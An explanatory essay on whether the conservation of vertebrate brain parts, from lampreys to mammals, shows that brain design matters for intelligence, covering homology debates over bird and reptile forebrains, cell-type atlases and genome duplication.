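# Conserved brain structure across vertebrates and whether brain design matters for intelligence

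## The argument from conserved brains to the importance of brain design

Vertebrates are animals with a backbone: fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Their brains differ greatly in size and in the behaviour they support, but nearly all have the same main parts, from the lamprey, a jawless fish, to the human. Biologists call a structure conserved when separate lineages keep it over long stretches of evolution. The main parts of the vertebrate brain have been conserved for more than 500 million years.

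That persistence has become evidence in a dispute about where intelligence comes from. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, solve unfamiliar problems and adjust behaviour to a goal. Some of it could come from brain design, meaning the parts, cell types, wiring rules and starting connections that the genome specifies. Some could come from the learning signal, such as a reward or a prediction error, which indicates how well a learning system is doing. People who emphasise brain design can argue that the same brain parts would probably not have persisted for so long if any other arrangement had worked as well.

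### The parts of a vertebrate brain

The hindbrain, where the spinal cord enters the skull, controls breathing, swallowing and heart rate. The cerebellum, which grows out of its upper side, makes movements accurate through trial and error; an animal that loses it can still move, but clumsily. The midbrain is further forward. Its roof (the tectum, or superior colliculus in mammals) maps the space around the animal and turns the eyes and body towards something of interest or away from something that looms.

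Everything in front of that is forebrain. The hypothalamus, at its base, regulates eating, drinking, sleep and the release of hormones. The thalamus passes information from every sense except smell up to the pallium. The basal ganglia help select actions and learn from dopamine, a chemical messenger. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022) write in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* that the output cells of the basal ganglia inhibit the brain's movement centres by firing constantly, and that an action starts when the cells inhibiting one of those centres stop firing.

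The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, where information from different senses comes together and can guide action. In mammals it includes the hippocampus, which supports memory and navigation, and the neocortex, a six-layered sheet that carries out much of perception and planning.

According to *Five Breakthroughs*, a review of brain evolution, the ancestors of vertebrates probably had counterparts of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, and early vertebrates added at least the pallium, basal ganglia, tectum, cerebellum and thalamus.

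In 1896 the German anatomist Edinger described the forebrain as a series of additions, with a "new encephalon", prominent only in mammals, on top of an unchanged "old encephalon". Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022), in *Refocusing neuroscience*, trace the influence of this picture into the 1960s and still find it in accounts of a newer cortex that controls an unchanged brain beneath it. They instead describe a common building plan, easiest to see in embryos, which each lineage modified by altering the nerve cells within the parts and the connections between them. If Edinger had been right, the most intelligent vertebrates would owe their intelligence to a part that the others lack, and we could infer little about it from the conservation of the rest.

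### The vertebrate family tree

How impressive the persistence is depends on how long the lineages have been apart. TimeTree, a public database, pools published estimates of when lineages split, which researchers obtain by comparing DNA and calibrating the differences against fossils. *The Evolution of Tau Phosphorylation and Interactions*, a study of a protein found in nerve cells, takes these dates from it:

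| Group living today | Split from the line that led to mammals |
|---|---|
| Lampreys and hagfish | 615 million years ago |
| Sharks and their relatives | 473 million years ago |
| Ray-finned fish, such as salmon and zebrafish | 435 million years ago |
| Amphibians | 352 million years ago |
| Reptiles and birds | 312 million years ago |

The order of the splits is more certain than their dates. For lampreys, Suryanarayana and colleagues use a date of about 560 million years ago, while *A lamprey neural cell type atlas* gives a range of 515 to 645 million. *Multi-locus phylogenetic analysis reveals the pattern and tempo of bony fish evolution* puts the split between ray-finned fish and the line that led to land vertebrates at 427 million years ago.

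The last two dates in the table may be too recent. In *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution*, Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2025) found a median date of 319 million years ago across 30 molecular studies for the split between mammals and the reptile-and-bird line. But they also reported clawed footprints, most likely from an early member of the reptile line, in Australian sandstone between 354 and 359 million years old. If the footprints are from that line, the split must be about that old or older. The amphibian split came earlier still, so its date would also have to move back, to perhaps 380 million years ago.

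Birds belong to the reptile branch. Brownstein, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic Distortion of Jawed Vertebrate Phylogeny*, compared 1,105 stretches of protein-coding DNA across 540 species and concluded that crocodiles are the closest living relatives of birds, followed by turtles. The group that contains birds and crocodiles arose near the time of the mass extinction about 250 million years ago. Dates within the ray-finned fish are much less certain. When the team left out gars, sturgeons and other fish whose DNA changes unusually slowly, the estimated ages of the major groups fell by 20 to 70 million years on average.

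The lamprey is a distant cousin of humans, not an ancestor. Both lineages have been evolving since their last common ancestor, so even if that ancestor lived 560 million years ago, the two branches together represent more than a billion years of separate evolution. The family tree also limits how a shared feature can be explained. If a bird and a mammal both have some arrangement of nerve cells, either their common ancestor had it well over 300 million years ago or it evolved twice.

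### What can differ between two learning systems

The contrast between brain design and learning signal is easiest to see in an artificial neural network, because there an engineer sets each of them separately. Such a network consists of simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training changes the weights. One step of the usual method looks like this:

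w₁ = w₀ − a · ∇L(f(x, w₀))

Here x is the data, such as a picture. The function f is the network's design, meaning how many units it has and which ones connect to which. Its starting weights are w₀. The function L measures the error in the output, which is the learning signal, and ∇ is the slope of that error, or how much it would change if each weight changed a little. The learning rule moves every weight a small step, of size a, in the direction that lowers the error. An engineer can change any one of the design, the starting weights, the learning rule and the learning signal without changing the other three.

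Suppose we train a network twice on drawings of handwritten letters, each by a different person. Both runs use the same network, starting weights and drawings, and differ only in the learning signal. The error counts how often the network gets the letter wrong in the first run, and how often it gets the writer wrong in the second. After the first run, the network's answers hardly depend on the slant of the strokes, whereas after the second, slant may be the best clue it has to the writer.

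The converse case, in which different networks learn from the same signal, has been measured. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave several kinds of network five drawings of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, then tested how well they sorted new drawings. Guessing would get 5% correct. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, reached 73.6% from random starting weights. A multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit and has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, reached 28.5%. The difference came from the networks' design, since both were trained on the same drawings with the same error signal.

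The same experiment shows why starting weights need a separate entry, since good ones made up for much of a poor design. When the researchers first tuned these weights on other alphabets, the convolutional network rose to 94.9% and the perceptron to 75.3%, slightly above the convolutional network's score from a random start. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, went from 11.9% to 89.6%. The tuning also adjusted the size and direction of the step for each weight, which changed the learning rule a little, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the starting weights.

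Bencomo and colleagues use the term inductive bias for anything, apart from the data, that influences which solution a learner finds. Its sources include the learner's design, its starting weights and the choice of error measure.

Brains have counterparts of all four, though they are harder to separate. The genome specifies both the layout of a brain and its starting connections, so "brain design" covers both. But comparative anatomy mostly reveals layout: which parts exist, which cells they contain and where the long connections run. It reveals far less about how strong the connections are at birth. Evidence that the layout is ancient therefore concerns only one part of brain design, and possibly the less powerful part if the results from artificial networks carry over to brains.

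In animals, the learning signal also comes from anatomy. Inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that respond to food or pain help generate rewards. If these circuits counted as design, design would matter by definition, so the question has to be what inherited structure contributes apart from generating the signal.

Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and earlier worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, made nearly the same four-way division in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He listed architecture, learning algorithm, initialisation and cost functions (also called loss functions, the L of the formula). His "personal hunch" was that "the field has neglected the role of these very specific loss functions". The summary at the head of the interview makes the stronger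 claim that the brain's secret lies in its reward functions and not in its architecture, but Marblestone himself allowed that evolution may have changed the architecture as well.

Geneticists use a confusingly similar phrase, "genetic architecture", to mean the number, frequency and effect sizes of the DNA variants that influence a trait. Thousands of variants influence height, most with tiny effects, whereas a single gene with a very large effect causes Huntington's disease. Genetic architecture describes how individuals differ, so a gene that every human carries in the same form plays no part in the genetic architecture of any human trait, even if it is indispensable for building the cerebellum. Discovering that thousands of variants influence intelligence test scores would therefore not show whether the brain's design is simple or intricate, or whether that design matters for intelligence.

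### The argument in five premises

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The major structures of the brain are the same across vertebrates.
2. Evolution had enough variation and enough time to replace them.
3. They lasted because they work well.
4. What they do well includes intelligence.
5. They contribute to intelligence through their design, and not only by supplying the learning signal.

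Therefore brain design matters to intelligence beyond the learning signal.

The interesting version of the conclusion is that a brain of the same size, with the same experience and learning signal but a different arrangement of parts, would be less intelligent, or at least intelligent in a different way. The claim that intelligence requires some design is trivial, since every learner has one and a heap of unconnected neurons would learn nothing from any reward.

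The first premise has good support for the brain's major parts. Suryanarayana and colleagues compared lampreys with mammals and concluded that the basic design already existed when the two lineages split. But *Pallial patterning and the origin of the isocortex* describes the lower part of the cerebral hemispheres, which contains the basal ganglia, as fairly conserved and the pallium as dramatically changed. This is a problem for the argument, because the pallium is the part most people would name first as the source of mammalian intelligence.

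Selection can only act on variants that embryos actually produce. Jawed vertebrates alone number more than 70,000 living species, in almost every habitat on Earth, and some of their lineages gained limbs and lungs. But if every mutation that rearranged the midbrain killed the embryo, neither the number of species nor another 500 million years would have helped a new arrangement evolve.

The third premise is an inference to the best explanation, and "work well" can mean two things in it. It can mean that a structure works better than any alternative that a few mutations could produce, or that it works better than the alternatives in general. Selection over a long period is some reason to believe the first, but an engineer deciding whether to copy the brain needs to know whether the second is true.

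A brain structure may work very well and still have nothing to do with intelligence. For example, the circuit that generates the breathing rhythm does its job very well and seems to have survived the change from gills to lungs. The fourth premise therefore needs its own evidence for each part of the brain. It is more plausible for the basal ganglia, which select actions and learn from their results, than for much of the hindbrain.

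The argument depends most on the fifth premise, because without it the other four could be true and the conclusion false. Suppose a structure lasted because it signals to the rest of the brain what is worth pursuing. It would be ancient, useful and essential to intelligent behaviour, but its contribution would be a learning signal. A structure's age doesn't show whether it contributes in this way or through internal wiring that makes learning faster or better. Distinguishing the two requires experiments that change either the wiring or the signal while holding the other fixed. Such experiments could support the conclusion even if the argument from conservation failed.

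### Rival positions

One position is that brain design matters because the right built-in structure lets an animal learn from far less experience. In Patel's interview, Marblestone mentions work in artificial vision, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas, that builds in the assumption that objects have surfaces and can hide one another.

Others hold that vertebrates share a brain plan and that some are more intelligent mainly because they have more neurons. The lamprey comparison by Suryanarayana and colleagues fits this view well, since it describes a plan that stayed the same while the number of neurons rose dramatically.

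People who think the learning signal matters most believe evolution stored information in the rewards and other signals that train a fairly general learner. Marblestone leans this way and draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts without learned content, and a steering subsystem, which holds innate reactions and generates rewards.

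Finally, development may prevent change. Embryos build later structures on earlier ones, so a mutation that removes an early step damages much else. On this view, the brain's parts have lasted because of how embryos grow, and they would have lasted even if they were mediocre.

These positions conflict with the argument at different points. If developmental constraints prevented evolution from replacing the parts, we can't infer that they lasted because they work well. Someone who favours the learning signal can accept everything up to the fifth premise. An advocate of scale can accept every premise and still object that a feature common to all vertebrates cannot explain why some are more intelligent than others. This is correct, but a shared design could be necessary for the intelligence of every vertebrate even if it explains none of the difference between a lamprey and an ape.

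The positions are also compatible. Although Marblestone is interested in reward, he told Patel that a larger human cortex could come from relatively few genetic changes because it mostly replicates what a mouse already has, which is close to what an advocate of scale would say.

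## What makes a structure in two species the same structure

The argument's first premise is that the major brain structures are the same across vertebrates. A lamprey's forebrain looks different from a human's, so the premise depends on what "the same" means.

In the anatomist Richard Owen's classic definition from 1843, organs in different animals are homologous if they are the same organ, whatever their form and function. Darwin's theory later explained that they are the same because both animals inherited the organ. The glossary of *Conservation and co-option in developmental programmes* therefore defines homologous traits by inheritance from a most recent common ancestor, which biologists can check against the family tree. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* (Puelles and Garcia-Calero, 2026) gives the noses of elephants and whales as an example. A trunk and a blowhole have little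 in common in shape or use, but both are noses inherited from an early mammal.

Convergence is similarity that two species did not inherit from a common ancestor. Insects and birds both fly, but their last common ancestor had no wings, so a shared function is weak evidence of homology. Whether two structures are homologous can also depend on how they are described. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly. Much of the disagreement about bird and mammal brains similarly depends on how the structures are described.

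Shared genes are also weaker evidence than they seem. The gene Pax6 helps to build both the single-lens eye of a mouse and the compound eye of a fly, although the two eyes evolved separately. *Primer and interviews*, an introduction to the evolution of body form, describes an experiment in which researchers switched on the mouse gene in fly tissue that would normally have become other organs. The gene started eye development, and the tissue grew extra units of a fly's eye.

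Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll coined the term "deep homology" for such cases in 1997, according to a University of Wisconsin press digest. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (McCune and Schimenti, 2012) explains it as the use of shared regulatory genes to build features that differ in form and ancestry. Each lineage inherits the genetic machinery but evolves the organ itself independently. So if the same gene is active in a bird's pallium and a mammal's neocortex, that doesn't prove their common ancestor had either structure.

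Even if two species evolved a structure independently, their common ancestor may have had something simpler. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* describes a common explanation of deep homology, in which separate lineages build on the same inherited cell type or small network of genes. Vocal learning may be an example in the brain. Songbirds and humans evolved it independently, but *Four principles of bio-musicology* notes that both rely on the gene FOXP2 and on homologous neural mechanisms.

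Two brain parts can therefore be the same in some ways and different in others. They can come from the same region of the embryo, or share a gene programme, cell types, a circuit, an adult shape or a function, but none of these similarities guarantees the rest.

### The same region of the embryo

Fossil skulls preserve only impressions of the brain, so anatomists have to infer the internal structure of ancestral brains from living species. Embryos often provide the best evidence.

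A vertebrate brain starts as a tube. Certain boundaries in its wall release signalling proteins, and cells switch on different genes depending on how far they are from these boundaries. This divides the wall into regions that Puelles and Garcia-Calero call developmental fields. The cells of a field signal to one another and build a particular part of the brain even after damage. If an experimenter removes half of a segment, for example, the other half can replace it.

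A field also limits what its cells can become. The protein FGF8 normally triggers the cerebellum to grow at the front of the hindbrain. When researchers put beads carrying FGF8 elsewhere in embryonic brains, an extra cerebellum with normal internal organisation could grow in any hindbrain segment, in the front of the midbrain and just ahead of the midbrain. None grew in the front of the forebrain or in the spinal cord.

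Field homology applies this to comparisons between species. Two adult structures are field-homologous if they grow from the same field, even if they look different. Fields in two species are the same if they have the same neighbours in the neural tube and express the same developmental genes. Puelles and Garcia-Calero illustrate this with the pretectum, a region just in front of the midbrain. Suppose it forms N clusters of neurons in birds and N + 3 in mammals. The pretectum as a whole is still homologous, but the three extra clusters have no counterparts in birds, unless they contain the same cell types as the bird clusters, divided into more groups.

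The method can lead to discoveries. In mammals, the claustrum is a thin sheet of neurons deep beneath part of the cortex, and birds were thought to have none. Puelles and his colleagues looked in the corresponding field of the bird brain for neurons that express a marker gene, Nr4a2, and found them just under the brain's surface. They regard these neurons as the bird's claustrum, even though they lie at a different depth and may have different connections.

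Georg Striedter and Glenn Northcutt, two comparative neuroanatomists, object to inferring adult homology so freely from embryonic homology. Different genes can drive the same developmental process in different species, and different processes can produce the same adult organ, so they would judge homology separately at each level. Puelles and Garcia-Calero reply that this requires a similarity between embryos that nobody requires between adults. They compare development to a thermostat, which keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather. The reply is fair, but if genes, processes and adult forms can all vary without counting against a homology, then judgments of homology depend almost entirely on position.

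Others complain that field homology is too vague. When a detailed match fails, Puelles and Garcia-Calero recommend falling back on the next larger field that matches. This almost always produces some homology, because at a coarse enough scale one vertebrate's whole forebrain matches another's. For the argument from conservation, the useful information is how detailed the match can get before it fails.

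### Where position misleads: the fish forebrain

"Position" here means a region's place in the order of neighbouring regions, not its place in the adult skull. The distinction matters in ray-finned fish, for example.

In most vertebrates, each side of the tube's front end bulges outwards around a fluid-filled cavity. The uppermost strip of the pallium ends up next to the midline, where it becomes the hippocampus or its counterpart. In ray-finned fish, the two walls instead bend outwards and down, which anatomists call eversion, and the thin roof between them stretches into a membrane. This puts the strip that was uppermost on the far outside and the strip that was lowest near the midline.

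The regions of the pallium run in roughly the opposite order in fish and mice, so the outer pallium of one does not correspond to the outer pallium of the other. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (He, Streelman and Qiu, 2026) treats part of the lateral pallium in cichlid fish as homologous to areas beside the mammalian hippocampus. Those areas lie near the midline in mammals, as the reversal predicts. But a simple fold that reversed the order would not put the main area that receives smell information towards the side, where it also lies in these fish, and anatomists still disagree about how the regions shifted.

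The fish forebrain is a good case for field homology because its adult shape changed drastically while much of its underlying order seems to have remained.

### Where appearance misleads: the bird forebrain

In mammals, the neurons of the neocortex are arranged in layers, and those of the basal ganglia beneath it are arranged in clusters. Most of a bird's forebrain also consists of clusters of neurons, so Edinger and his successors thought it was greatly enlarged basal ganglia. They also believed that basal ganglia produced only instinctive behaviour, and so concluded that birds acted on instinct.

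Jarvis, Güntürkün and Bruce (2005), in *Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution*, describe how this theory shaped the names of brain regions. The striatum is the main input region of the basal ganglia. Fish supposedly had a "palaeostriatum", to which amphibians added an "archistriatum", reptiles a "neostriatum" and birds a "hyperstriatum". Only mammals were thought to have evolved a "neocortex".

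The American neuroscientist Paul MacLean based his triune brain model on the same ideas in the 1960s. He divided the human brain into a "reptilian complex" (mainly the basal ganglia) for instinct, a limbic system for emotion that early mammals had added, and a neocortex for reasoning. Carl Sagan's 1977 book *The Dragons of Eden* made the model famous, and it survives in talk of a "lizard brain".

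Evidence against the layered picture accumulated from the 1960s on. In mammals, the enzyme acetylcholinesterase and the endings of dopamine neurons are concentrated in the striatum. In birds, they are concentrated only in a limited area at the base of the forebrain. The supposed "neostriatum" and "hyperstriatum" above it receive visual, auditory and touch signals from the thalamus, as the neocortex does. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the pallium makes up about 75% of the cerebrum in birds, much as in mammals.

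The order of additions was also wrong. Fish have basal ganglia, so these did not originate with reptiles. Fish also have a hippocampus, which MacLean assigned to the limbic system of early mammals. The "neo" in neocortex is doubtful as a claim about age, since Jarvis and colleagues suggest that the hyperpallium, the uppermost part of a bird's pallium, may have evolved after the six-layered cortex.

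The names stayed in use for decades after the theory was abandoned. Harvey Karten and William Hodos suspected in 1967 that the names were misleading, but kept them in their atlas of the pigeon brain because everyone used them. Specialists agreed on replacements at a forum at Duke University in July 2002, and Reiner, Perkel and colleagues published them in 2004 in *Revised Nomenclature for Avian Telencephalon and Some Related Brainstem Nuclei*. The neostriatum became the nidopallium, most of the archistriatum became the arcopallium, and the hyperstriatum became the hyperpallium and the mesopallium.

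The forum named the bird's actual basal ganglia after their mammalian counterparts because it considered the homology well established. The new pallial names imply only that a region belongs to the pallium. Reiner and colleagues thought that matches between particular parts of the bird and mammal pallium were still too uncertain to include in the names, and they had reason to be careful because the names they were replacing had implied incorrect homologies.

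### Comparing species cell by cell

Single-cell RNA sequencing has since let researchers compare the neurons themselves. A cell that is using a gene copies it into RNA. Researchers separate brain tissue into single cells or cell nuclei, attach a different molecular tag to the RNA from each one, and sequence all the RNA together. The tags show which RNA came from which cell. This produces a list of thousands of numbers for each cell, one for the activity of each gene, and software groups cells with similar lists into candidate cell types.

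Comparing these lists between species is harder, because genes duplicate and disappear over time. One gene in a lamprey may correspond to three in a human. He and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the protein sequences of 11 species, from sea lamprey to human, and sorting related genes into 5,419 sets. They then described each cell by its average activity in every set:

E(c, S) = (1/n) · Σ x(c, g), summed over the genes g in S

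Here x(c, g) is the activity of gene g in cell c, and n is the number of genes the species has in set S. Because of the averaging, a species with extra copies of a gene doesn't get extra weight.

The team applied this to 300,905 forebrain cells. After reducing the data to its main dimensions of variation, they calculated an average profile for each cell type in each species and measured the distance between profiles p and q:

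d(p, q) = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Cells of the same type from two species were generally closer together than cells of different types. The software aligned the species without using the cell-type labels from the original studies, so those labels could not have produced the agreement. But most of these types were very broad, such as excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and several kinds of support cell. Excitatory neurons could remain recognisable as such however much their wiring changed. More informatively, inhibitory neurons from different species grouped by the part of the embryonic forebrain they came from.

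Many studies condense such comparisons into a mapping score, a number that rises as the cells of two groups more often turn out to be each other's closest matches. A high score is good evidence of similar gene activity. It is weaker evidence of common descent, for several reasons:

- Software can find a closest match even when the true counterpart no longer exists in one of the species. A match means more if it is mutual and clearly better than the alternatives.
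- Cells that do similar work may have come to use similar genes independently. One of He and colleagues' sets contains only synuclein genes, which are active in mature neurons of many kinds, so two neurons could resemble each other on this measure just because both are mature.
- The data for each of the 11 species came from a different study. Software that removes differences between laboratories may also remove real differences between species.

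A low score is ambiguous too. Lamprey neurons were consistently the most distant in He and colleagues' comparison, but we would expect this after 500 million years of drift even if they are homologous to ours.

A score also doesn't show where a cell was born or what it connects to. Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) warn in *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* that adult gene profiles leave the case for homology incomplete until someone traces the cells to their embryonic origins. They also discuss a case in which the cell types match but the circuits differ. Part of the front of the dorsal ventricular ridge, the large mass of clustered neurons in the reptile pallium, receives sound information in crocodiles, but the mesopallium, the bird region with matching cells, does not.

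### What the dorsal ventricular ridge corresponds to

The dorsal ventricular ridge is the hardest case because it makes up so much of the pallium in birds and reptiles. In birds it contains the mesopallium, nidopallium and arcopallium, which do much of what the neocortex does in mammals. Researchers have disagreed for half a century about whether the ridge is also homologous to the neocortex.

Most of the debate now refers to a model that divides the embryonic pallium of all these animals into four parts. Jiménez and colleagues summarise the matches it implies:

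| Part of the embryonic pallium | Mammals | Birds | Other reptiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial | Hippocampus | Hippocampus | Medial cortex |
| Dorsal | Neocortex | Hyperpallium | Dorsal cortex |
| Lateral | Claustrum and insula | Mesopallium | Lateral cortex |
| Ventral | Pallial part of the amygdala | Nidopallium and arcopallium | Dorsal ventricular ridge |

In this model, the hyperpallium is the bird's counterpart of the neocortex, and the ridge corresponds mainly to the amygdala, a group of nuclei involved in emotional learning, and to the claustrum. One rival model has six parts, with an extra region between the dorsal and lateral parts and another at the back of the ventral part. A second rival model replaces sharp divisions in birds with a continuous gradient of cell populations arranged in columns.

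Karten proposed instead that the ridge is homologous to the neocortex, because the two contain similar circuits. In a mammal's auditory cortex, sound information from the thalamus arrives in layer 4, passes to layers 2 and 3, and leaves through layers 5 and 6. In a bird, it arrives in a cluster of neurons called field L2, passes to other neurons in the nidopallium, and leaves through the arcopallium. Karten concluded that the common ancestor already had this chain of neurons, arranged in clusters, and that the clusters later became layers in mammals.

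Jarvis and colleagues list some genetic support for this. The input neurons of birds and mammals both express the genes ROR-β and EAG2, and the output neurons of the arcopallium and layer 5 both express ER81. But other genes did not fit the scheme, and in 2005 nobody had checked whether the three kinds of bird neuron arise from the same embryonic cells as the cortical layers.

The case for matching the ridge to the amygdala and claustrum starts with the embryo. Luis Puelles and others found that the ridge and these mammalian structures grow from corresponding places, with similar patterns of the regulatory genes EMX1 and PAX6. If they are right, the ridge's cortex-like circuit evolved separately from the cortex. But their argument relied partly on EMX1 being absent from the mammalian regions matched to the nidopallium, and later work that traced cells from the embryo found many cells with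 EMX1 in the lateral amygdala.

More recent work on reptiles mostly supports matching the ridge to the amygdala and claustrum. Jiménez and colleagues mapped regulatory genes in a turtle and a gecko and combined their maps with earlier studies of connections and single cells. They match most of the front of the ridge to the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, where sensory information enters, and the back to the amygdala nuclei that send information out. Another part of the front, which is distinct in geckos, resembles the claustrum. Several 2025 studies of bird neurons also suggest that the bird and mammal circuits evolved separately.

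Birds still don't fit neatly. Much of the arcopallium sends its output to sensory and motor areas. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, a study of chicks, describes this as very different from the mammalian amygdala. In He and colleagues' comparison, cells from the nidopallium grouped with cells from the hyperpallium, although these regions come from different parts of the embryo according to the four-part model. Either cells from separate regions came to use similar genes, or the model's boundaries matter less than its supporters think.

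The two readings may also be less opposed than they look. *The proto-cortical amygdala* (James, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) reviews extensive similarities between the neocortex and the basolateral amygdala, the part of the amygdala usually compared with the ridge. Both come from the pallium, have similar neurons and are densely connected with each other. If the two are this alike within one mammal, a bird region could easily resemble both. The paper also calls the basolateral amygdala an early form of neocortex, which is harder to accept as a claim about evolutionary history because the amygdala of a living mammal has been evolving for as long as its neocortex.

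The embryonic evidence makes the amygdala and claustrum the better match for the ridge as a region, at least in reptiles. But if Karten's homology is wrong, the similarity he observed in the circuit is a case of convergence and still needs explaining.

### What the first premise claims at each level

The premise is a different claim at each level, and the evidence for it varies accordingly.

| Level | What "the same across vertebrates" claims |
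|---|---|
| Embryonic region | All vertebrate embryos divide the brain into the same major regions, with the same neighbours |
| Gene programme | Those regions use regulatory genes that they inherited together with the region, and did not recruit separately |
| Cell type | The broad classes of neuron descend from a common ancestor, and so do some finer types |
| Circuit | The main connections between the major parts descend from a common ancestor too |
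| Adult shape | Nothing, since homologous parts can be layered, clustered or folded the other way |
| Function | Nothing directly, since homologous parts can take on new work and unrelated parts can do the same work |

The argument works only if the premise holds for cell types and circuits, because brain design includes both. Two species could have matching embryonic brain regions and still differ in most of that design.

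The basal ganglia meet this standard well, at least between birds and mammals. Jarvis and colleagues report that in both groups the striatum develops from an embryonic zone with the same regulatory genes and receives dopamine from the midbrain. It also contains the same two main kinds of output neuron, one of which seems to promote planned movements while the other inhibits unwanted ones. For the pallium, the premise is reasonably secure for the embryonic region and the broad cell classes, but least secure for the circuits that perform the functions of the neocortex, which birds and mammals may well have evolved separately.

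## What all vertebrate brains share and how far they have varied

If lampreys and mammals both inherited a feature, it must have existed before their lineages split. A feature found only in jawed vertebrates is harder to date, because it could have arisen after the split, or arisen before it and been lost in lampreys. The lamprey brain is therefore the best living evidence on the argument's first premise.

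### What a lamprey brain contains

*A lamprey neural cell type atlas* reports usable RNA sequencing data from 159,381 brain cells of adult and larval sea lampreys. It sorts the adult cells into 151 types, 95 of them neuronal, and the larval cells into 120. Because sequencing separated cells does not record where each cell was in the brain, the study also measured the activity of 93 marker genes directly in brain slices.

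In both lampreys and mice, a neuron's gene activity depends more on which part of the brain it comes from than on whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Inhibitory neurons near the front of the forebrain rely on DLX genes, while those in the midbrain and hindbrain rely on others, such as TAL and GATA2/3. Broad groups of cells also matched well between the two species, including astrocytes (a kind of support cell) and the excitatory neurons of the cerebral hemispheres. The researchers propose that each of these groups is a cell-type family, whose members all get their identity from the same core regulatory genes, and that the families already existed when the two lineages split. They don't claim that each lamprey cell type has a counterpart in the mouse.

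The cerebellum of a jawed vertebrate contains huge numbers of tiny granule cells and a smaller number of large Purkinje cells. The team found no lamprey cells with the marker genes of either type, but the atlas may have missed a few rare cells, because other researchers have detected regulatory genes of both types in lamprey embryos. Suryanarayana and colleagues describe the lamprey's cerebellum as rudimentary, just a rim of tissue across the top of the hindbrain. A proper cerebellum seems to have evolved after the ancestors of jawed vertebrates split from lampreys and before sharks branched off, since sharks have a well-developed one.

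Many fish have cerebellum-like structures in the hindbrain that process signals from the senses that detect electric fields and water movement. In the skate, a relative of sharks, granule cells in both the cerebellum and these structures use the genes Pax6 and Cbln1. *Morphological development of the dorsal hindbrain in an elasmobranch fish (Leucoraja erinacea)* suggests that the cerebellum-like structures came first, and that the cerebellum evolved when the genetic programme for building them duplicated or expanded.

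Lampreys also lack oligodendrocytes, the cells that wrap nerve fibres in myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up signals. Their genome lacks some key oligodendrocyte genes. But lamprey astrocytes use several genes typical of oligodendrocytes, so oligodendrocytes probably evolved from astrocyte-like cells.

The evidence is mixed on how closely the lamprey's pallium resembles the mammalian cortex. Suryanarayana and colleagues describe separate areas for vision, touch and movement. The visual area preserves a map of the retina, and electrical stimulation of the motor area moves the eyes, mouth or trunk. About 22% of the neurons are inhibitory, roughly the same as in mammals. Yet the atlas team found no differences in gene activity between these areas. The excitatory neurons use many of the genes found in the mammalian cortex, but in other combinations. The team concluded that the lamprey's pallium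 corresponds to the whole pallium of land vertebrates, before it divided into four parts.

### Genome duplication and the origin of the cell-type families

Amphioxus is a small, fish-shaped animal without a backbone and one of the closest living relatives of vertebrates. In *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 5,568 cells from the amphioxus brain with existing data from humans, mice, a lizard and the lamprey. They grouped each species' cells into clusters, assigned the clusters to families and used software to find clusters that matched in both directions between species.

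Among the four vertebrates, about 76% of the links between clusters of neurons stayed within a family, as did 91% of the links between other cells. These figures slightly overstate the similarity, because the families are broad (all excitatory neurons of the midbrain belong to one) and the researchers had used the same matching software to help decide which family a cluster belonged to. The regulatory genes are better evidence, since many families used the same ones in at least three of the four species. The software also made some obvious mistakes, such as pairing the lamprey's red blood cells with the oligodendrocytes of jawed vertebrates. An average of only 157 gene pairs supported that match, compared with 906 for astrocytes.

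Most amphioxus neurons resembled several vertebrate cell families at once, and the regulatory genes that distinguish one vertebrate family from another were active across many kinds of amphioxus cell. Even in the hypothalamus, where amphioxus and mice both have dopamine neurons and hormone-releasing neurons, the key regulatory genes differed. Amphioxus support cells matched those of vertebrates better, but only as a broad group. Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the families arose after the ancestors of vertebrates split from those of amphioxus but before lampreys split from jawed vertebrates.

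During that interval, the entire genome of early vertebrates duplicated, leaving a spare copy of every gene. The genome duplicated again in jawed vertebrates and tripled separately in the line of lampreys and hagfish. Most of the extra copies later disappeared, but copies of genes that regulate development were more likely to survive.

Zhu and colleagues considered two ways the duplications could be connected with the new cell types. The cell types might have evolved first, and the duplicated genes might have spread among them later. Alternatively, an ancestral cell might have used several genes together, and their duplicates might then have become active in different cells, making those cells more distinct. Amphioxus branched off before the duplications, so its cells can help decide between these accounts.

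The genes Sox9 and Sox10, for example, are copies of one ancestral gene. In jawed vertebrates, Sox9 helps turn precursor cells into astrocytes, while Sox10 directs the development of oligodendrocytes. Amphioxus has a single gene, SoxE, in their place. Some of its support cells use SoxE together with a relative of Olig2, another gene that vertebrates need to make oligodendrocytes. We would expect this if duplication came first. Across all the gene families in the study, about 78% of the changes in the set of cells marked by a gene involved copies dividing up an older role, while about 21% involved a new role.

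The results don't prove that the duplications were necessary. Zhu and colleagues point out that other lineages have duplicated their genomes without any sign of similar innovation. But if their account is right, the main families of brain cells arose under unusual genetic conditions. The later stability of these families could mean that they worked well, or that genetic conditions rarely allowed so much change again.

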